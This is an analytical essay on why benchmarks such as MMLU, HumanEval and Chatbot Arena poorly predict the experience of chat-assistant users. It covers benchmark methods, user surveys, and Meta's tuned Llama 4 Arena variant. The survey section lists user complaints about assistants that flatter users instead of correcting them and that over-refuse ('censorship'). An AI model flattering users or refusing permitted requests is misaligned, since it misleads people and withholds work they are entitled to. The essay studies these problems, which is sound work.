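# Why MMLU, HumanEval and Chatbot Arena fail to capture the user experience of chat assistants

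## What MMLU, HumanEval and Chatbot Arena measure

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are programs that answer written requests in ordinary language. Developers, journalists and buyers compare them largely by benchmarks, which are standard tests that turn a system's answers into a score. Three of the most cited are MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; HumanEval, a set of small programming exercises; and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two answers to the same request.

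MMLU, HumanEval and Chatbot Arena each produce a score for a model, the trained network that produces text. People usually use a model through a platform, the whole product a company builds around it, which includes a chat interface (the website or app where people type), a memory of earlier conversations, content filters, usage limits and a price. Most benchmark runs instead use an API (application programming interface), which lets programmers' own software send text to the model and get text back. The company may add a system prompt to the chat interface, standing instructions that come before the user's message and that the user usually cannot see, so answers to the same question can score differently through the chat interface and the API.

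### MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU to measure how much a model had learned from the web pages and books in its training data. Models had matched people on each of the two previous standard tests of language understanding within about a year, and the newer tests of common sense covered abilities that almost every child has. MMLU therefore covers material that people have to study. Students collected 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, and sorted them into 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The score is based on 14,079 of these questions, with at least 100 per subject.

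Every question has four options. In one item from high school mathematics, the model must pick how many numbers the list 25, 26, ..., 100 contains:

- A: 75
- B: 76
- C: 22
- D: 23

The answer is B, because both ends count (100 − 25 + 1 = 76). Option A is there for anyone who just subtracts.

In the original procedure, the tester sends the model a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject, up to five solved examples, the new question and the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the tester takes the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the answer, so the model never writes a sentence. The score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, and blind guessing earns 25%.

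Hendrycks and colleagues chose this format because free text is hard to grade. That is reasonable for a test of knowledge, but it leaves out nearly everything a chat user reads, such as the explanation, the tone, the length and any admission of doubt. The average score also hides large differences between subjects. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, scored 43.9% overall, but 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, so students of those two subjects would have had very different experiences with it. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the team estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, based partly on real exam results and partly on educated guesses.

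Leading models have since reached or passed the human baseline on MMLU, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). The report's chapter on responsible AI notes that almost all leading developers still publish results on capability benchmarks of this sort. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with over 12,000 questions and ten options per question, separated models more clearly for a while. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo scored about one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. By early 2026, the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro all scored between 87.0% and 91.2%. On the original MMLU, rewording the prompt could change a score by four or five points, so a one-point lead there was never much use to a buyer.

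### HumanEval

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval together with Codex, an OpenAI model with extra training on public code. HumanEval measures whether a model can turn a short description into a working program. It has 164 Python programming problems. Each gives the model the opening line of a function and a docstring (a plain-English note on what the function should do), and the model has to write the rest. In one of the easier problems, the model must write a function, incr_list, that adds 1 to every number in a list. The researchers wrote all the problems by hand because GitHub, the code-hosting site that supplied the training data, already held solutions to many published exercises.

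HumanEval grades solutions with unit tests, short pieces of code that call a function with a known input and compare the result with the correct one. For example, given [1, 2, 3], incr_list must return [2, 3, 4]. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and a solution counts only if it passes all of them. Earlier evaluations usually compared the text of the model's code with that of a reference solution, but Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often outscored right ones this way. Running the code comes much closer to measuring what a programmer cares about, though only for the behavior the tests cover.

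A model can write a different program each time it tries, so the unit of measurement is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. The tester generates n attempts at a problem, counts the c attempts that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success.

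Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass. For k = 1, the result is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five attempts, of which 21 contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that simpler estimates such as 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83, are biased. They generated 200 attempts per problem and averaged the results over all 164 problems.

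The score depends heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure assumes that someone can use the unit tests to pick out a correct program, but a programmer who wants one suggestion from an autocomplete tool has no such tests. Chen and colleagues also tested Codex-S, a version with further training on standalone functions. A hundred attempts included at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems, but the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability was correct for only 44.5%. For a third of the problems, the model wrote a correct program but the user would have received an incorrect one.

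The paper also mentions that GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant programmers could install, ran on a distinct production version of Codex. Even in 2021, then, the published score was for a different model than the one in the product.

### Chatbot Arena

Many requests, such as one for a wedding speech, have no single right answer, so neither an exam nor a unit test can grade the responses. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason for building a test on human votes. It also argues that fixed questions leave no room for the back-and-forth of real use and leak into training data over time. The site began in spring 2023 as an academic project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), already described the essential features of anonymous models, random pairings and a public ranking.

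In Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any request and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and can keep chatting before deciding. The models' names appear only after the vote, and the researchers filter out conversations that mention a model or company by name. Because visitors compare two answers instead of scoring each one, the researchers don't need thousands of people to use a rating scale the same way.

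By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The average conversation had 1.3 turns, where a turn is one message and its answer, so roughly 70% or more of conversations ended after a single turn.

To get from votes to a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns pairwise votes into one score per competitor. Each language model has a strength, written ξ, and the probability that A beats B is

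P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξB − ξA))

A computer then searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models that were never paired can still be compared through opponents they share. The site first used Elo ratings, the chess system, which adjust after every game. In December 2023 LMSYS switched to Bradley-Terry because it gave far more stable ratings and more precise confidence intervals.

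The published scores still look like chess ratings. In code from the project that *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces, the base is 10 and the scale is 400, so for a lead of D points the expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With D = 100, the power of ten is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 votes in 100. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change them.

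In January 2026 the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena, shortened the name to Arena and reported more than 5 million monthly users. On 22 November 2026 the text ranking of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and drew on 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1,493. Under the rating formula, that 34-point gap means the leader should win about 55% of its votes against the fifteenth-placed model. Its 7-point lead over second place corresponds to 51%. In Arena's ranking for software questions, first and second place were one point apart.

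Arena publishes a rank spread beside each model's position, showing the best and worst rank the model could hold given the margins of error on all the scores. Researchers dispute whether some developers have tuned their models to the ranking, but the gaps between models' scores are small even if every vote is sound.

Chatbot Arena's method keeps changing. LMSYS (2024) added a correction for the style of answers. Since May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the ranking has also included votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site turns into a contest partway through. These chats include earlier conversation and tend to involve longer and harder requests, so they bring the test closer to everyday use. They also introduced a bias toward models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier turns, and Arena added a term to its statistical model to remove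 it.

### Crowding at the top

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) uses HumanEval as its opening example and then tries to measure saturation across 60 benchmarks. Its saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the gap expected from chance alone. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to what chance would produce. The paper counts values of 0.7 and above as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reach that level.

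The ordering of the benchmarks by saturation looks solid, but the finding that nearly half are saturated depends a good deal on how saturation is measured. Akhtar and colleagues estimate the noise from the square root of the number of questions, rather than the full number, so that a few enormous tests do not dominate the comparison. If the best model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth scores 88%, they calculate the noise as if the test had 100 questions. The noise is then 4.4 points and the saturation index is 0.82, which is high. With all 10,000 questions, the noise would be 0.44 points and the index would be practically zero. When they repeated their analysis without this discount, the benchmarks kept much the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category.

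Saturation on a valid test, where every leading model does well, may simply mean that models have mastered the task. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a saturated benchmark can still screen out weak models but becomes less reliable for ranking models with similar scores. A model that scored 45% on MMLU today would be a poor choice for homework help. A user choosing between models that score 90% and 91% will have to decide on other grounds, and Stanford HAI expects cost, speed and reliability to matter more as scores converge.

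### From the score to the product

Ecological validity is how well a test result predicts behaviour in real use. An MMLU score has little ecological validity for someone who wants a tactful email, and more for someone who wants exam facts. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) consider Chatbot Arena a significant advance in ecological validity because real people bring their own requests. They object that it still measures the quality of isolated answers, in one exchange or a few, and reduces it to a single number, while users weigh accuracy, speed, style, permissiveness and cost together.

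In the November ranking, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502 points and a median cost of 24 cents per task at its "Max" setting for reasoning effort (how much work the model does before it answers). Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 1,498 points at about one cent per task. Arena lists these prices next to the scores, but its voters didn't pay them, and a subscriber to either company's app may not get the setting used for the ranking.

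Much of what people live with in a chat assistant therefore stays out of view:

- the interface, since the tests run through an API or on Arena's own website
- memory of earlier conversations
- long use, over dozens of messages or months of updates
- content policy, meaning what the platform refuses or filters
- speed, which has no separate place in any of the scores
- price, along with the limits on how much a subscriber may use

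## A survey of users on seven chat platforms

Asking users is one way to learn about the many parts of a chat assistant that the tests leave out. In late 2025, Awan and colleagues ran an online survey about seven platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek (a Chinese assistant), Grok (from Elon Musk's company xAI), Mistral (a French assistant) and Llama (Meta's family of openly released models). They recruited respondents through professional networks and Reddit communities, mainly ones about AI, machine learning and productivity tools.

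The questionnaire drew 388 responses. Its first version left DeepSeek and Mistral off the list of platforms, so the researchers based their comparisons on the 237 people who answered the second version. They were not typical of the public. Among the 171 who gave full details about themselves, 28% were software developers, 22% were students and almost 80% used AI chat tools daily or nearly every day.

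For each platform they had used in the past six months, respondents rated their overall satisfaction from 1 to 5, the importance of nine possible reasons for choosing it, and its performance on six kinds of task. They also said whether it was their first AI chat tool, which plan they had, and how they would react to a price rise. At the end, they could describe in their own words their biggest frustration and the feature they most wanted.

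About 82% of respondents used at least two platforms, so the researchers could have compared how the same person rated different platforms. They instead used statistical tests that treat each platform's ratings as if they came from a separate group of people, which loses much of the benefit of having the same people rate several platforms.

### Close scores, different reasons

| Platform | Ratings | Mean satisfaction (1–5) | 95% confidence interval |
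|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 3.50–4.10 |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 3.60–3.97 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 3.51–4.04 |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 | 3.31–3.71 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 3.14–3.86 |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 | 2.72–3.92 |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 | 2.39–3.52 |

An overall test found a difference among the seven platforms (p = 0.012, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large about 1.2% of the time). Awan and colleagues attributed it mainly to Llama, which most of its users reached through other companies' interfaces. Because a few of the 21 possible pairs of platforms would look different by luck, the researchers set a stricter threshold for each pair, and none met it.

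Users gave different reasons for choosing the three leaders. ChatGPT users rated interface design most important (4.06), ahead of speed (3.86), fit with their work (3.83) and answer quality (3.55). Claude users put fit with their work first (3.84), followed by answer quality (3.80), and rated interface design 3.47. DeepSeek users' main reason was word of mouth (4.02), and they rated both interface and speed 3.00. Only Grok users put content policy first.

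The largest gap in the survey is between two groups rating ChatGPT. The 100 respondents who had started with it gave it 4.16 on average, and the 39 who had tried another assistant first gave it 2.82. Awan and colleagues think the gap reflects anchoring, where a first experience sets the standard for later ones. That's plausible, but self-selection could also explain it. Someone who began with Claude and uses ChatGPT only occasionally has probably found something they like better, and some who started with ChatGPT and hated it will have stopped using it before the survey.

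Whatever the cause, a platform's average depends heavily on who rates it. If half of the ChatGPT raters had started on another platform, and each group's average had stayed the same, ChatGPT's score would have dropped to 3.49, just below Gemini's.

The research team sorted the 170 answers about frustrations by theme, without an independent check on the sorting, so the counts are rough:

| Frustration | Responses | Share |
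|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (invented facts or citations) | 38 | 22.4% |
| Censorship | 26 | 15.3% |
| Losing track of earlier instructions | 17 | 10.0% |
| Usage limits | 15 | 8.8% |
| Slow responses | 14 | 8.2% |
| Not following instructions | 13 | 7.6% |
| Wordiness | 13 | 7.6% |
| Repetition | 10 | 5.9% |
| Poor reasoning | 8 | 4.7% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing instead of correcting) | 5 | 2.9% |

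Usage limits and slowness, the complaints that clearly concern the service around the model, make up 17% of the answers. Even with censorship set aside, 61% are about the quality of what the model writes. Little of this would show up on MMLU or HumanEval. A model can answer a multiple-choice law question correctly and still invent a court case when a user asks for one, and neither test includes a conversation in which the model could forget an instruction. The feature requests are similarly mixed, and the most common are image and video generation (16%), memory across conversations (12%) and better factual accuracy (9%).

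### Does capability stop mattering?

Awan and colleagues infer from the near-tie at the top that the leading models may have passed a threshold of capability, beyond which interface, style, content policy, price and links with other software may matter more to users than small gains on automated tests. Their claim is cautious and could well be right, but their survey provides little evidence for it.

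The main problem is that they never compare satisfaction with benchmark scores. They mention big differences in benchmark performance among the three leaders but leave calculating a correlation to future work. BGR's *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT, According To Users*, an undated article from the time of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, allows a very rough comparison. It listed ChatGPT fourth on Chatbot Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models. Gemini's users in the survey were, if anything, less satisfied than ChatGPT's, which fits the idea that rankings and satisfaction diverge. But the difference was not significant, and nobody knows how many of those users had the top-ranked model.

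The sample is also too small to show that the leaders are equal. If the Claude and ChatGPT ratings are treated as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them runs from about −0.33 to +0.37. To meet the researchers' threshold for comparing pairs of platforms, the difference needed to exceed half a point, which is more than half the 0.85-point gap between the best and worst platforms.

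A five-point scale makes small differences even harder to see. Someone who finds one assistant good and another slightly better will probably give both a 4. Awan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that making people choose between platforms might reveal preferences their scale missed.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 US users that asked about trust in two ways. The platforms looked the same when users were asked about AI in general, with 35–37% of each major platform's users expressing trust. But 59% of the people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness put Claude higher, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. The two questions differ in subject as well as format, so this isn't a clean test of rating scales, but it does show that a tie on one question is weak evidence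 of a tie on another.

Awan and colleagues also misread some of their survey answers. They asked how important interface design had been in choosing a platform, then treated the low figures for Claude and DeepSeek as signs of weak interfaces. But someone who likes DeepSeek's interface may still have chosen the platform because it was free and a friend recommended it. Lewis and Sauro asked users directly how easy the products were to use in *The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software (2025)*, and found no significant difference between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

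Capability still seems to matter to users. On technical and analytical tasks, respondents to the Awan survey rated Claude 4.00 and Gemini 3.19. That gap is statistically significant and nearly three times the gap in overall satisfaction between the two platforms. Zou found that only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, but 33% of those who used AI to code had it as their main choice for coding. People who need code seem to notice which assistant is good at it. It is unclear from either result whether a coding benchmark would have predicted the preference.

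The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), which has measured Americans' satisfaction with companies since 1994, also found that capability matters. For *Americans Are Split on AI* (2026), it surveyed 2,711 people in March 2026, 44% of whom had recently used an AI platform. In ACSI's analysis, functional capabilities and trust in data security affected satisfaction most. The survey measured capabilities as users perceive them, and someone who likes a product may rate everything about it highly. Still, the finding is evidence against the view that users of today's assistants have stopped caring how well they work.

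### Other surveys, other winners

Different surveys disagree about which platform is best, as we would expect if the leading platforms really are close. The polling company YouGov surveyed current and former users in the UK from March to July 2026. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reports the results as net scores, roughly the share of users who are satisfied minus the share who are dissatisfied. Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026) analyzed 17,012 English-language reviews from Google's and Apple's app stores in *What Users Think of Generative AI*. The Lewis and Sauro scores below come from 153 US users in early 2025 and combine ease of use with usefulness.

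| Source | Measure | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awan and colleagues | Satisfaction, 1–5 | 3.80 | 3.78 | 3.51 |
| ACSI | Satisfaction, 0–100 | 73 | 73 | 76 |
| YouGov, via TechRadar | Net satisfaction | 56.2 | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| Lewis and Sauro | Ease and usefulness, 0–100 | 77.3 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Average stars, 1–5 | 3.19 | 3.86 | 3.50 |

Claude ranks first in two rows and last in two others, while Gemini ranks last in the first row and first in the second. Microsoft's Copilot, which Awan and colleagues didn't cover, came second in the ACSI ranking with a score of 74 and first in app store ratings with 3.99 stars.

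Some of the differences between platforms are noise. In the Lewis and Sauro study, Gemini's lead over Claude only just reached significance, and there was no real difference in willingness to recommend, with scores from 39 for ChatGPT to 43 for Claude. Their firm, MeasuringU, surveyed 420 US users in May 2026, this time including Grok. According to ZURB's *You finally have a yardstick for AI chat*, scores for ease and usefulness ranged from 77.8 for Grok to 83.3 for ChatGPT, but again the differences were not significant. Gemini had led on that measure a year earlier. ACSI gives no margins of error with its platform scores, so its three-point gap between Gemini and ChatGPT might not mean much either.

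The platforms also have different users. Lewis and Sauro counted how many of ten technical activities each person did, and the average was 4.7 for ChatGPT's users, 5.8 for Gemini's and 7.0 for Claude's. Zou found that people whose main assistant was Claude were 33 years old on average, compared with 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini. Age matters because ACSI's youngest group, Gen Z, gave AI platforms an average score of 69, while every older generation gave them 74. If Gen Z's share of users were 20 percentage points higher for ChatGPT than for Gemini, that alone would lower ChatGPT's ACSI score by one point relative to Gemini's.

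Recruitment adds to this, because a survey that finds its Claude users on Reddit may reach different ones than a general poll would. The Awan sample had 37 Claude users for every 100 ChatGPT users, while the figures in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), which covers American adults in general, imply about 14 per 100.

YouGov's combined score includes former users as well as current ones. ChatGPT's current users were 63.7 points more satisfied than its former users, so every extra ten percentage points of former users in the sample would lower its score by more than six points. A platform that many people tried and dropped will score badly on this measure even if its remaining users are very satisfied. The share of former users can't fully explain Claude's lead, since Claude had the highest score among former users and the second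 highest among current ones.

Changing the question can completely reverse the ranking. YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026) reports that 33.7% of recent US users of generative AI named ChatGPT as the tool they most preferred using, 18.2% named Gemini and 6.1% named Claude. Few people will name a product they have never tried, so preference among all AI users depends heavily on how many people have tried each product, while satisfaction among a product's own users does not depend directly on that number.

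The app-store ranking also reflects problems unrelated to the quality of a model's answers. Hossain and colleagues used software to sort reviews by topic and tone, and the most negative topics were advertising (91% of reviews negative), signing in (89%), server errors (83%) and subscription prices (73%). Claude had the most reviews about signing in, many of them complaints about having to give a phone number. People who couldn't get past that step may never have seen an answer from the model, and no benchmark would measure their experience.

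App-store reviewers are also volunteers. To give the software enough text to work with, Hossain and colleagues dropped all reviews of fewer than ten words, about 66% of the English ones. The dropped reviews averaged 4.41 stars, against 3.54 for the rest. The rule may also have skewed comparisons between apps, since the researchers' own breakdown implies that it removed about 88% of Gemini's reviews, 80% of ChatGPT's and 48% of Claude's. They argue that the comparisons remain sound because the same rule applied to every app.

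If the short reviews averaged 4.41 stars for every app, putting them back would lift Gemini from fourth place to a tie for first with ChatGPT, at about 4.3 stars, and drop Copilot from first to third. Claude would still be last, but with about 3.8 stars instead of 3.19. The reviews also cover different periods. All the ChatGPT and Gemini reviews are from May 2026, while Claude's go back to March and include a surge around the time Anthropic changed its limits on free use.

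### Where benchmarks do predict ratings

There is direct evidence that benchmark scores can help predict what people like, and none of these surveys shows otherwise. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tested four versions of Llama 2 Chat, an older Meta model. The versions differed mainly in size, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They ran each version through a large set of standard tests, including MMLU and HumanEval, which gave 160 scores per version.

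The researchers then paid people to compare each model's replies with those of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. The requests were everyday ones, such as how to make minestrone or reword a complaint about a parking space in a friendlier way. The study included 11,291 comparisons of single replies and 2,081 of conversations lasting 3 to 15 turns. At least three people from a pool of 2,104 judged each comparison on a seven-point scale. Averaging their ratings by topic gave 55 human scores per model.

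Most benchmark scores correlated positively with most human ratings. The best predictors included MMLU's sections on nutrition, sociology and college computer science. Human ratings for two kinds of request, help with language and open-ended questions, did not correlate with most benchmarks. For safety and for prompts that tried to draw out dishonest or harmful answers, models with higher benchmark scores tended to get lower human ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety tests may not be very good.

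The team also tried to predict human ratings from benchmark scores. They fitted a formula to three of the four models, used it to predict how people would rate the fourth, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. Most predictions were close to the real ratings.

This is a better test of the question than anything in the Awan survey because it compares benchmark scores with human judgments of the same models. Its weakness is that every correlation is based on only four models, all from one family. Within a family, a bigger model tends to be better at almost everything, so nearly any two measures of quality would rise together.

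The small number of models also limits the more elaborate analysis. Schaeffer and colleagues report that three underlying dimensions account for the whole pattern of correlations, but with four models there can't be more than three. The prediction formula was fitted to three models using about 150 benchmark scores, so infinitely many combinations of weights would have fitted perfectly. The researchers warn against reading too much into the predictions.

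The raters also saw only text. They had no app to sign in to, no message limit and no bill, so their judgments are closer to Chatbot Arena votes than to satisfaction with a product. The result is still a serious objection to dismissing benchmarks altogether, because when models differed widely in ability, those that scored higher on exam-style tests also gave the everyday answers people preferred.

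### Why prediction fails among close leaders

The two findings are compatible, because a correlation tends to weaken when the things being compared differ less, a problem statisticians call restriction of range. Height, for example, is a useful predictor of basketball ability across the whole population but a much weaker one among professionals, nearly all of whom are tall.

Each of six imaginary assistants has a user rating equal to its benchmark score divided by 25, plus a bonus or minus a penalty for the rest of the product, such as its interface, limits and price.

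| Assistant | Benchmark score | Part from ability | Part from the product | User rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2.00 | +0.20 | 2.20 |
| B | 60 | 2.40 | −0.30 | 2.10 |
| C | 75 | 3.00 | +0.10 | 3.10 |
| D | 88 | 3.52 | +0.30 | 3.82 |
| E | 89 | 3.56 | 0 | 3.56 |
| F | 90 | 3.60 | −0.30 | 3.30 |

Across all six, the correlation between benchmark score and user rating is 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. A buyer who knew only the scores would be right to avoid A and B. Among D, E and F, however, the correlation is −1, so a buyer who picked the highest score would get the lowest-rated of the three. Differences in ability account for at most 0.08 points between those three ratings, and differences in the rest of the product for up to 0.60.

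In this example, an extra benchmark point adds 0.04 to the rating at the top of the table, just as it does at the bottom. Capability still matters to these users, but the leaders differ too little in it for the effect to show. So even if Awan and colleagues had found no correlation between benchmark scores and satisfaction among Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, that would not have shown that capability matters less once models are good enough.

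The real leaders look a lot like D, E and F, at least on older tests such as MMLU-Pro, where their scores are close together. Llama was the only platform that stood out in the Awan survey, and it came at the bottom, where a difference should appear if this account is right. But Llama had 21 ratings, and most of those users were on third-party interfaces, so it's impossible to say how much of its low score was due to the model.

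If models get much better, satisfaction should stay about the same if there is a threshold, but rise if the leading models are just too close together now. Awan and colleagues propose a study that could help settle which explanation is right by following the same users over time and comparing changes in their satisfaction with changes in Arena ratings. It would need models that improve a lot during the study and a satisfaction scale with more than five points.

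## Chatbot Arena, Llama 4 and the limits of blind votes

Comparing users' satisfaction with a model to its Arena rating only makes sense if they are using the version that earned the rating. In April 2025, Meta advertised a rating for Llama 4 that belonged to a different version from the one it released.

### The Llama 4 episode

On Saturday 5 April 2025, Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download and run. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) promoted Maverick partly by citing the score of 1,417 that "an experimental chat version" had earned on Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena. That score put the experimental version in second place, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

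The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers reading Meta's documentation noticed that the company had submitted one version of Llama 4 Maverick to Chatbot Arena and released another to the public. The submitted version, listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was "optimized for conversationality".

Two days after the release, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customized to appeal to human voters. In the same statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena published more than 2,000 of the variant's battles, promised to test the released version and announced a change to its rules. The battles showed long, heavily formatted answers with plenty of emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). By 12 April, the released Maverick was also ranked, in 32nd place.

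A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat version that also did well on Arena. The Verge noted that Meta hadn't explicitly broken Arena's rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumor that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions and blamed the uneven quality people were seeing on services that were still setting the models up. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported.

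The fall from second to 32nd doesn't prove that the released Maverick was bad. The gaps between models were often tiny, and Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the high score didn't help anyone choose a model. Simon Willison, an independent researcher who had been impressed by the second-place ranking, told The Verge that the score was now "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that earned it.

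### What style control adjusts for

Arena already had a partial defense against this kind of tuning. Style control, the correction it introduced in 2024, tries to separate what an answer contains from how it looks. It adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that turns votes into scores. With only length included, the formula becomes

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (extra length of A's answer)

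The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. The effect of length, γ, is estimated from all the votes at once.

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, a log-odds of 0.41, but A's answers are usually much longer. If the extra length accounts for 0.20 of that, as estimated from all the votes, the difference in strength accounts for the remaining 0.21. A should then win about 55% of votes when the answers are equally long.

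With style control, which corrects for length and formatting, the experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth, still far above where the released version ended up. Length and formatting therefore probably explain only part of the variant's success, though the comparison is loose because places on the ranking aren't evenly spaced. If voters also liked its chatty tone, style control would leave that advantage in the score.

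The correction for style can also remove too much. A longer answer may win because it includes a step that the shorter one missed, but the formula treats that extra length the same as padding. The effect of style also varies with the kind of request. In August 2025, Arena found that style had a different effect in its web search ranking and turned the correction off there by default while it investigated.

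Accuracy is a separate problem, since a plain, short answer can still be wrong. In July 2026, Arena (2026) launched a ranking based on factual accuracy as well as people's preferences.

### The best of many tries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased models on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 counting the separate ranking for questions about images. Google had 10 on the main ranking, and no academic lab had any. The researchers identified these models by collecting battles from the site between January and March 2025, as part of an audit covering about 2 million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to be getting too few battles.

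A company could test many variants under disguised names, release the one with the highest score and never publish the others' results. This inflates the published score even when the variants are equally good.

Suppose every variant's true score is 1,200, but votes are noisy, so a test gives either 1,180 or 1,220 with equal probability. A company that tests one variant gets 1,200 on average. If it tests two, the better score is 1,180 only if both score 1,180, which happens a quarter of the time. The average best score is therefore 0.25 × 1,180 + 0.75 × 1,220 = 1,210.

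| Variants tested | Chance that all are unlucky | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1,200 |
| 2 | 25% | 1,210 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1,215 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1,219 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,220 |

Singh and colleagues checked this on the real site by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points. With that much noise, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 21 points too high on average.

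The researchers' simulation suggested a larger effect, but they describe it inconsistently. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another about 50 points from testing 20.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena gives big companies more data to learn from. Each battle gives the companies whose models take part a real user's request. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for 29.7%. Companies collect extra requests through private variants, and Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of a day's battles, while models from the startup Reka never appeared in more than 3.3%.

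Old requests are useful because visitors repeat them. In the researchers' data, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

To see how much such data could help, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model on data that was 0%, 30% or 70% from Arena. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

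| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. MMLU is a poor test of that, because practice at answering chat requests is unlikely to teach a model chemistry. Testing the model on everyday requests from outside Arena would have shown more clearly whether it had become more useful or had just learned what Arena's visitors like.

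### Arena's reply

Arena disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Criticism | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can add 100 points to a score | That number came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades to zero as new votes arrive. |
| The same model, submitted twice, got different scores | The margins of error overlap, so this is ordinary noise. |
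| Big companies got special access to private testing | Any company can test as many variants as Arena has room for. Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as companies such as xAI or OpenAI. |
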